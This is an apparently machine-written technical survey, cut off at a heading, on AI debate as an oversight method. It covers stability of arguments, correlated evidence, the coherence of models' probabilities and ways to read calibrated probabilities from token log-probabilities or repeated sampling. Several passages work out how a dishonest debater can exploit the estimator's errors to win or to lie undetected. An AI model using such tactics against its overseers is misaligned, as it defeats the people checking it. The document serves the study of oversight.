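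When Alice picked a subclaim, the debate continued with Bob's conditional probability for it, given the truth values that the random number generator had drawn for the earlier subclaims. Those values are simulated, but the human judge will rule on what is actually true. In the factoring example with ten intervals, the generator makes the first nine subclaims true in one debate out of ten. Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is then correctly 0, because exactly one subclaim is false. But the tenth subclaim is actually true nine times out of ten. Alice can pick it, say that 0 is too low, and gain 0.9 on average, even though she doesn't know where the factor is and Bob has reasoned perfectly. If she always picks the subclaim whose conditional probability is furthest from 0.9, she gains about 0.23 per debate from the human verdict.

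The 2026 revision defines stability through marginal probabilities. The tenth subclaim keeps its probability of 0.9 regardless of what the generator draws, and Alice's bet again has an expected value of zero. But the new definition has to allow for correlated errors. If Bob's errors all occur together, an error of $\varepsilon$ in every subclaim can produce an error of $\varepsilon$ in the main claim, however much evidence Alice has given. Any argument that could fail has a stability of at least 1, so we can no longer assume that errors shrink between the subclaims and the main claim.

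### Honest arguments that are not stable

Readers of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post noticed that the 2025 definition was very demanding, since it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. The marginal definition allows such proofs, but an honest author's guaranteed payoff can be very small. For example, a proof with 100 steps has stability 100, and with one level of subclaims its honest author can count on a payoff of only 1/10,000 of the weight of the human verdict.

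Barnes objected that many honest arguments are unstable when put in a form a person can follow. She thought debaters might still know which part of such an argument to examine. Someone who understands the theory behind a primality test has concepts for quickly judging whether a proposed lemma is right, while nobody has a comparable shortcut for factoring a large number. She wanted a protocol that would accept a large and unstable argument when the debaters have such a shortcut. Stability can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on how the subclaims combine, not on how easily a debater could find a false one.

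The reply to this objection argues that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, since the soundness bound holds without it. It leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. It also points out that stability is of little use unless Alice can answer her own subclaims. For example, a mathematician can re-encode a problem as a polynomial over a finite field, whose many values supply independent evidence about the answer, but Alice could not compute those values. The reply answers the worry about lying but concedes the worry about coverage, since an honest Alice with a long proof is no better off.

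Instability also occurs outside long proofs. One reader's example was whether the largest human being is male. The answer is almost certainly yes if a random man is slightly more likely than not to be larger than a random woman, and almost certainly no if he is slightly less likely than not to be, so a tiny error near 50% reverses the conclusion. Another participant suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and the participant wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that debate.

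### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 paper used redundancy for stability, replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. John von Neumann had proposed a similar way to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The pieces of evidence had to be independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that no number of questions to the human judge could establish that they were.

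A short calculation shows how much a little dependence costs. Take $n$ pieces of evidence, each wrong with the same probability, and let $v$ be the variance of a single error (counted as 1 if the piece is wrong and 0 if it is right). If every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the share of wrong pieces has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\bigl[\,n v + n(n-1)\,c\,v\,\bigr] \;=\; \frac{v}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)c\bigr]$$

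With $m$ independent pieces it would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent pieces:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

With a correlation of $c = 0.01$, 100 pieces of evidence are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 91. Adding more evidence can't raise the equivalent number above $1/c$, which is 100.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, applies this to the 2025 construction. In its main example, every piece of evidence depends on the same assumption. With some small probability that assumption is flawed and every piece is wrong; otherwise every piece is right. Each piece then has exactly the error rate that the construction allows, so checking pieces one at a time does not reveal the problem. The majority vote fails as often as a single piece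 does, however many pieces there are.

The note also derives a worst case from the error rate and the correlation alone, using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far above its average. For a very large number of pieces with error rate $\mu$, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

$$\frac{c\,\mu(1-\mu)}{c\,\mu(1-\mu) + (\tfrac12 - \mu)^2}$$

For an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is about 0.23%. A hundred independent pieces would produce a wrong majority less than once in $10^{30}$ cases, so the effective number of 100 makes a majority vote look more reliable than it is. The effective number describes the spread of the average and is a poor guide to rare failures such as a wrong majority.

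The note isn't quite right to call its blind spot the extremal case. At a correlation of 0.01, the worst case is a condition that occurs about once in 430 cases and makes half the pieces wrong. When all the pieces fail together, the correlation is 1, and the formula gives a limit of 19% although the vote fails only 5% of the time. This doesn't affect the main point, but it does affect the proposed remedy, which is to estimate the correlation from past debates and distrust the vote when the limit is too high. A condition this rare could easily be absent from a few hundred debates, and the note adds that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

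The objection applies to the earlier preprint. The marginal definition of stability already allows for the worst dependence among Bob's errors, so redundancy that might be illusory doesn't count toward stability. Correlated evidence can still mislead Bob. If he treats 40 studies as independent when they share a dataset, his probability for the main claim may be far too close to 1 even if each of his 40 estimates is right.

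### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

The protocol penalises Bob for inconsistent probability estimates, so it matters whether language models obey the rules of probability across related questions. All the results here come from question answering outside debate.

An early test, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), found that models' judgements often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When models were asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's do. Other researchers have scored forecasting models by the arbitrage profits a trader could make from their inconsistent forecasts. Alice can exploit inconsistent estimates much as that trader would.

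Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. For a claim $X$ and a hidden fact $Z$ that is either true or false, it requires

$$P(X) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z) + P(\text{not } Z)\,P(X \mid \text{not } Z)$$

Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log or the track records of several sources, and answered in separate conversations so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. It wrote each probability as a number, so the test measures stated confidence. Potash then measured the gap between the direct answer for $X$ and the value computed from the parts in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

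| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square over a subset of questions that Potash asked in three wordings. The average gaps are based on only 90 items, and the persistent gap was clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging over wordings removes most of GLM's gap and not Gemini's.

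All seven models were nearly consistent when the records gave every probability and the task was a calculation. The gaps were largest on the items most like a debate, where the claim was true only if all its subclaims were and the records described the reliability of the sources in words such as "usually". The average gap on these items was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A direct answer of 0.69 and a computed answer of 0.50, for example, have a gap of 0.80. On such a claim, Alice would gain 0.19 times that level's weight by correctly saying that Bob's first number was too high.

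To profit from her bet, Alice has to predict whether Bob's later numbers will imply a higher or lower probability than his first. The models had no common bias that would make this easy. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to rate claims higher than their parts implied, Gemini tended to rate them lower, and most of the variation was between items. But Alice sees Bob's first number before she bets. If it is high because of a chance effect of wording, his later numbers will on average imply a lower probability, and she can profit from that too. Bob can reduce this part of the loss by averaging his estimates over several wordings of the claim.

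Estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent model, with an average gap of 0.08, but its direct answers were off by 0.34 on average.

A large gap between a model's direct answer and the value computed from its subclaim estimates is a usable warning of error. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this is arithmetic, since two different answers can't both be right. An experimenter also can't tell from the gap which number to keep. When Gemini's answers conflicted badly, the computed value was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller error on average. More reasoning didn't guarantee consistency either, since the two most consistent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek used 16,900.

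### A debate that asks for no probabilities

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues avoids these difficulties by not asking Bob for estimates. At each level, Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true or false. Bob works out the weights $t_i$ from the definition of stability. If they add up to more than an agreed limit $\rho$, the argument is too sensitive and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, choosing subclaim $i$ with probability

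$$\frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}$$

and the debate continues on that one. After the last level, the human judge checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

In the example of the 60 studies, Bob picks one of the 40 favourable ones, each with the same probability. If Alice is wrong about the main claim, at least ten of those 40 must be faulty, so he lands on a faulty one at least a quarter of the time. The general argument is just as short. If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, the subclaims she has answered wrongly form an outcome-changing set. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most $\rho$, so Bob hits it with a probability of at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, he catches her with a probability of at least

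$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d}}$$

This holds for every individual question and every strategy Alice might use. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims correctly. With stability 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and 293 debates expose it with probability at least 99%. A full three-level tree with 60 subclaims under each claim would have 216,000 claims at the bottom.

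Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgements only by asking for them. Suppose each step of the argument has a stability of at least $\rho$ and all the bottom-level claims are different. Then for any checker that asks the human $m$ questions, there is a set of bottom-level claims that would change the main answer if reversed, and the checker asks about any of them with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. If it asks about none of them, it can't tell whether the main claim is true. To be right 90% of the time whether the main claim is true or false, it needs at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ questions, or 52 in the example with three levels. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and an honest Bob helps it.

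A guarantee on this class of problems therefore does not require calibrated estimates. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine. The number of debates is of the same order, $\rho^d$, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate for training with probabilities, and it depends on stability in both protocols.

Estimates could still help when Bob has relevant knowledge. If he strongly suspects three of the 40 studies, the sampling rule makes no use of that suspicion. The lower bound treats human judgement as a black box, so it doesn't show how much he could gain by using his suspicion. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat the bound by drawing on Bob's own ability to solve the problem.

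Probabilities also allow for an honest debater's uncertainty. In the new protocol, Alice has to call every subclaim true or false. Suppose her answer to the main claim is right but she disagrees with the human on 1% of the claims that reach the bottom. Over 293 debates, she would lose at least one about 95% of the time, so a single loss would not prove that she lied. The overseer would need thousands of debates to distinguish her 1% loss rate from the 1.6% that a liar can achieve. In prover-estimator debate, if Bob gives such a claim a probability of 0.99, she can accept his estimate and lose nothing.

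## Reading a probability from the answer token

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model then picks one. If the next token is a verdict on a claim, those probabilities contain an estimate of whether the claim is true. Reading them takes one prompt and no repeated sampling, so it uses less compute than the other source that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.

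### From log-probabilities to one number

The experimenter shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true, and ends the prompt where the verdict should come. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave the model a question, a proposed answer and two labelled options, (A) True and (B) False. They ended the prompt with "The proposed answer is:" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two labels.

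Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability, so 0 means certainty and −0.69 means one half. A verdict can also have several spellings, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and each spelling is a separate token. Suppose the claim is "this function returns the list in ascending order" and the model gives these values:

| Next token | Log-probability | Probability |
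|---|---|---|
| "True" after a space | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| "True" | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| "true" | −2.81 | 0.06 |
| "False" after a space | −1.71 | 0.18 |
| "false" | −3.91 | 0.02 |
| All other tokens | | 0.12 |

The experimenter adds up the spellings of each verdict and divides by the total for both:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{0.42 + 0.20 + 0.06}{(0.42 + 0.20 + 0.06) + (0.18 + 0.02)} = \frac{0.68}{0.88} \approx 0.77$$

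Comparing only the most common spelling of each word would give 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. The division discards the 0.12 that the model assigned to other continuations, such as the start of an explanation. That does little harm here, but if the discarded share were 0.9, the result would compare two words the model was unlikely to write.

Some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used the top five from GPT-4o and assigned a probability of 0 to any missing answer option. This makes little difference for the least likely of five exam options, but on a true-or-false question it makes the estimated probability of "true" exactly 1 whenever no spelling of "false" is listed. If the claim is false, the logarithmic scoring rule then gives an infinite penalty, compared with about 6.9 for an estimate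 of 0.999. It is safer to use the probability of the last listed token as an upper limit for each missing spelling.

### Wording, order and examples

Changing the prompt can change the probability even when the claim stays the same. BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, by default lists answer choices without letters and has the model write its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues got better calibration when they added letters and read the probability of a letter. Without letters, the model may divide its probability between two versions of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

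They also replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell because even their largest model chose this option too rarely. Including 20 worked examples in the prompt did not fix this. A model can be well calibrated when it compares concrete answers but do badly when it has to reject them all. An estimator has to judge each subclaim on its own, without rival answers to compare, so the true-or-false format is the more relevant test.

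The prompts that Kadavath and colleagues printed always list True first, as option A, so a model biased towards the first option would overrate every claim. An experimenter can check for this by asking with the options in both orders and averaging the log-odds. If the model gives True a probability of 0.85 when it is listed first and 0.65 when it is listed second, the average corresponds to about 0.76. This cancels a position bias that is constant across claims, but not one that varies from claim to claim. Averaging over several wordings of the claim helps in the same way, as in Potash's consistency tests.

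When Kadavath and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers without any worked examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples brought the probabilities into line with the observed frequencies but improved AUROC much less. The models could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the examples mainly taught them which probabilities to assign.

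Kadavath and colleagues drew most of these examples at random from the test set, so the prompt also showed what kind of question to expect and roughly how often the proposed answers were true. An estimator in a debate would need settled subclaims that resemble the ones the prover is about to write. Those are harder to get, and the prover can change her style so that they no longer resemble her subclaims.

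Including five of the model's own sampled answers in the prompt also helped it judge whether any one of them was correct. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and worked maths solutions, which are closer to the arguments in a debate.

### Correcting the number with labelled claims

If the probabilities are too extreme, the experimenter can collect claims whose truth is known and fit a correction. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies them by a number $a$ and adds another, $b$:

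$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The fit usually minimises the logarithmic penalty on the labelled claims. With $T = 2.5$, a raw probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.90 becomes 0.71. Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct the estimate if only 30% of the claims rated 0.5 are true. Platt scaling can, because $b$ shifts every estimate in one direction. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.5$, a raw 0.99 becomes 0.79. As long as $T$ and $a$ are positive, neither method changes the order of the claims, so AUROC stays the same.

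This temperature is separate from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. If an interface reports probabilities after applying a sampling temperature of 0, they will all be 0 or 1, so the experimenter needs to know whether the interface applies the sampling temperature before reporting probabilities.

Changing $T$ cannot move a probability of exactly 1, which some models return often. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, raw confidence was 1.0 for 22.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 45.7% of GPT-4o mini's. The paper's correction, which first transforms the raw confidence scores, brought the average calibration error below 0.05 on most benchmarks.

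A correction also depends on the data used to fit it. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) applied temperature scaling to BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models used as classifiers. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on data like the training data. On unfamiliar data, it helped to train the models with softened labels that discourage certainty. Subclaims in a debate will often be unfamiliar, since the prover gains by finding claims on which the estimator's usual correction fails.

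### Pretrained and post-trained models

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, at four sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their true-or-false test used each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong option chosen at random, so half the proposed answers were true. The largest model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well except near 0 and 1, where they were too extreme.

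They then had models rate their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, missing-word, maths and programming questions. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, although models tend to find their own text more plausible. These results are encouraging for token probabilities, but they come from question answering. A random wrong option is also easier to reject than a false subclaim that an opponent has written to look true.

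OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The test used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A to D on part of MMLU. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was significantly worse afterwards. Because the comparison covers only the start and end of post-training, it can't show which stage caused the decline.

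Calibration also differed between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

The training objectives offer a plausible explanation for the effect of post-training. Pretraining penalises the negative log-probability of the actual next token, which is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the right answer. Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$ and the model answers "true" with probability $r$. Its expected reward is

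$$rp + (1-r)(1-p)$$

The expected reward is linear in $r$. If $p$ is 0.7, answering "true" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while always answering "true" earns 0.70. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of answering "true" towards 1 for any claim that is more likely true than false.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account with three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with a proper scoring rule, were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses. The paper measured calibration over the meanings of the models' answers, so it is only indirect evidence about the probability of a "true" or "false" token.

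Adjusting the temperature can reverse some of the damage. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

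### Comparison with stated confidence

Alternatively, one can ask a post-trained model to state its probability in words or numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five models trained with human feedback, using 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The table shows expected calibration error for two of the models. In the rows with four guesses, the model gave four answers with a probability for each, and Tian and colleagues scored the most probable one.

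| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, frequency of its most common answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, frequency of "true" as its verdict | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| GPT-3.5, stated confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, stated confidence, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, frequency of its most common answer | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
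| GPT-4, stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

For these two models, stated confidence was generally better calibrated than answer frequencies, especially when the models had to consider several answers. But with one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its answer frequencies on two of the three sets.

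The comparison is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it appears. Many commercial models did not return log-probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated their probabilities from ten samples per question. In the second row of the table, the calibration error almost equals the Brier score on every set (0.165, 0.309 and 0.476). That would happen if GPT-3.5 answered "true" in all ten samples for nearly every question, since both measures would then equal the share of wrong answers. Ten samples cannot distinguish a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.9999, but the token probability itself might have. Temperature scaling also hardly changed this row, as expected if most of the estimates were exactly 1.

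Michael and colleagues read actual token probabilities from GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, science, logic and reading questions. Stated confidence and token probabilities had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was slightly better in most cases. The token probabilities were usually higher than the stated confidence. But the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which Michael and colleagues recognised as a serious bias. So neither study compares stated confidence with the probability of a verdict given before any written reasoning.

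Stated confidence also has weaknesses. Across the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested, it averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. In the test closest to rating a subclaim, they gave each model a question and a ready-made answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About 52% of the answers were correct. Calibration error varied widely between models. It was 0.02 for OpenAI's o3, 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose confidence averaged 96%.

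Models also tend to state round numbers. On questions about life expectancy, 91% of the probabilities from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. A debate with three levels and stability 4 can require estimates within 0.0016 of the truth, and multiples of 5% are far too coarse for that. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%, although extra digits don't make a number more accurate.

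### When the model reasons first

A model that reasons before answering writes a long text and then its verdict. If $r$ stands for a possible reasoning text, the model's overall probability of answering "true" is

$$P(\text{true}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{true} \mid r)$$

The answer token gives only $P(\text{true} \mid r)$ for the one text $r$ that the model wrote. If that text ends with "so the claim is true", the next token will almost certainly be "true", even if the model could easily have written a different argument.

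Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning texts conclude that a claim is true, after which the verdict token "true" has a probability of 0.99. The other 30% conclude that it is false, after which "true" has a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of "true" is about 0.70, but an experimenter who samples one text reads either 0.99 or 0.01. If claims like this are true 70% of the time regardless of which text the model writes, an estimate of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A single reading has an expected score of 0.41, which is worse than always saying 0.5. A prover who knew the right probability would gain 0.41 per claim on average, at full weight, because the prover sees Bob's number before betting. Bob could recover the 0.70 by averaging over many reasoning texts, but he would have to sample the model repeatedly.

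In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered common-sense multiple-choice questions and judged whether prompts were safe. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and read the probability of the final decision token. That probability exceeded 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task, whether or not the decision was right.

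They then tested whether the token merely repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. They replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning it had written for a different question, where it had reached a different answer. In 92% to 100% of cases the model switched to the answer in the inserted text, and the new answer again had a probability close to 1. The token evidently repeats the conclusion of the preceding text, even when that text is about another question. Because the inserted text took the place of the model's own reasoning, the experiment doesn't establish that an estimator would adopt a prover's conclusion as readily.

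The same study trained the models in three ways, each on 500 labelled examples per task. The first taught the model to give the correct verdict immediately. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right verdict after reasoning. The third added a term that pushed the decision token towards certainty after a right verdict and towards equal probabilities after a wrong one. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

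| Training | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: ECE | Safety: accuracy | Safety: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Immediate verdicts | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| Reinforcement learning with the added term | 82.4% | 0.106 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

An estimator that always outputs 1 has a calibration error equal to its error rate. After reinforcement learning, the model was wrong on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and had a calibration error of 0.148, close to the 0.162 it would have had if it always output 1, so its probabilities carried little information beyond the verdict. Models that gave immediate verdicts without reasoning were better calibrated, but they also had a different training objective, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

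The added term helps, but its target probability is still too high. If the model's "true" verdicts on a kind of claim are right 70% of the time, the average target for the chosen verdict is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. With a standard logarithmic penalty on the correct verdict, the target would be 0.70.

It is also possible to use the probabilities of the whole reasoning text. On maths questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found lower calibration error with the full text than with the answer alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the confidence intervals overlapped. The geometric mean of the token probabilities often worked better than the ordinary average:

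$$\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is more sensitive than the ordinary average to a few improbable tokens. If 95 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.98 and five have 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.946 and the geometric mean is 0.924. Those five tokens may mark doubtful steps in the calculation, but they may also be unusual word choices. The geometric mean need not equal the probability that a claim is true, so it should be checked, and probably corrected, on labelled claims.

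Another option is to take the estimate before the reasoning starts. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it reached is correct. For a subclaim, an immediate true-or-false token can't just repeat the conclusion of the reasoning, but it also loses whatever the model would have discovered by reasoning. That loss may be small for a simple factual claim and large for a step that takes several calculations to check.

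Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration either. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident and became more so the longer they reasoned, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning didn't raise accuracy.

### Access to log-probabilities

The method works only if the experimenter can see the probabilities, and papers differ on how available they are. Yaldiz and colleagues say token probabilities are mostly available, even for models behind a commercial interface, while *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) treats them as not directly accessible in deployment. Michael and colleagues could get the top five tokens from GPT-4o, but they could not get log-probabilities from o3 or usable ones from DeepSeek's models. They reported token probabilities for only three of their 11 models, GPT-4o and the two Llama models, which they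 ran themselves on a cloud provider's GPU. Providers can change what they return, so an experimenter has to check the current documentation for the exact model.

This limits what a debate experiment can measure. Comparing the two debaters' token probabilities, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, requires access to both models. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, an experimenter can always read the full distribution, but Michael and colleagues found that recording it slowed their Llama runs considerably. An estimator that gives immediate verdicts would need to record only one token position per subclaim.

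## Estimating a probability from repeated samples

An experimenter who can't see log-probabilities can run the model many times and count its responses. In verdict sampling, the prompt contains the claim, the model outputs "true" or "false", and the estimate is the share of "true" verdicts. In answer sampling, the prompt contains only the underlying question, and the estimate is the share of answers that agree with the claim. For the claim "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", the prompt could be "Is it true that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932?" in verdict sampling and "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" in answer sampling.

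Answer sampling keeps the claim out of the prompt, so the prover's wording can't sway the model. But it needs a question with several possible answers. If the claim is "this function never returns a negative number", the natural question is whether it ever does, and sampling answers to that question is nearly the same as repeatedly asking the model whether the claim is true.

The answer a model is most likely to write can differ from the one it rates most likely to be correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, collected ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 1,000 trivia questions. The two answers matched on only 592 questions.

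### When repetition adds information

Suppose the model gives a one-token verdict without reasoning, and the software samples at temperature 1. Each run then returns "true" with the probability the model assigns to that token. If that probability is 0.70, about 70 of 100 runs will return "true". The 100 runs give a noisy estimate of a number that was available from one run, so repeated sampling makes sense here only if the interface doesn't expose token probabilities.

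The share of runs that answer "true" estimates the model's token probability only at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, so a model that gives "true" a probability of 70% at temperature 1 outputs it in about 84% of runs at temperature 0.5 and in every run at temperature 0.

Repeated sampling adds information when the model reasons from scratch in each run. Within a run, the verdict token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning before it, so the probability of a "true" verdict is usually close to 0 or 1 by that point. The share of "true" verdicts over many runs estimates how often the model's reasoning leads to that verdict. Averaging the token's probability over the runs would give nearly the same result.

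### How many samples a debate needs

If the model says "true" in 17 of 20 runs, the estimate is 0.85, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.08$$

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it to 0.04 takes 80 runs.

When all the verdicts agree, this formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. If the model returns "false" at a rate $f$, the chance of seeing no "false" in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$, so any rate up to $3/n$ is reasonably compatible with a sample with no "false". If all the verdicts are "true", the rate of "false" could be as high as 15% after 20 runs, or 3% after 100. A simple remedy is to add an imaginary "true" and an imaginary "false" to the count, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21/22, or about 0.95.

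On an ordinary benchmark, the noise does little harm. With 20 runs and a long-run share of 0.85, it adds only about 0.006 to the expected Brier score. The noise does more harm in a debate because Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, the right probability for each is 0.85, and Bob estimates each from 20 runs of a model whose long-run share is exactly right. The largest of his ten errors will be about 0.15 on average. If Alice can run the same model many more times, she can see which estimate is furthest off and in which direction, and bet accordingly.

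A debate with three levels of ten subclaims has 30 probabilities to estimate, so sampling each one 20 times takes 600 responses. At 500 reasoning tokens per response, which is what the models that used the fewest tokens in Potash's tests needed, that would be 300,000 tokens per debate. At the 16,900 tokens that DeepSeek used, it would be about 10 million. Even then, 20 runs are far too few to reach the accuracy of 0.0016 that a debate with stability 4 can require. For a claim with a probability of 0.9, a standard error that small takes about 35,000 runs, so a debate with 30 such claims would take over a million.

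### Grouping answers by meaning

Answer sampling requires the experimenter to group answers by meaning before counting them, because "1932", "It opened in 1932" and "in the year 1932" are different texts with the same meaning. Verdict sampling avoids this practical difficulty.

Two older methods rely on such groups, and *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) gives a short account of both. In self-consistency, Wang and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning and took the most common final answer, which raised accuracy by up to 18 points on reasoning benchmarks. Farquhar and colleagues used the spread of the answers as a warning sign. Their measure, semantic entropy, is

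$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven out of ten give 1932, two give 1931 and one gives 1930, it is about 0.80. A model that is guessing tends to scatter its answers and gets a high value.

Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it can't serve as Bob's probability for one claim. In the example, it is 0.80 whether Alice claims 1932 or 1930. Bob needs the share of answers that agree with her claim, which is 0.7 for 1932 and 0.1 for 1930.

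The usual rule for grouping answers is also slightly wrong for testing a claim. It groups two answers if each implies the other, as judged in many cases by a separate language model. Applied strictly, it would separate "March 1932" from "1932", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. An answer only needs to imply the claim to count in its favor, even if the claim doesn't imply the answer.

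### Semantic calibration

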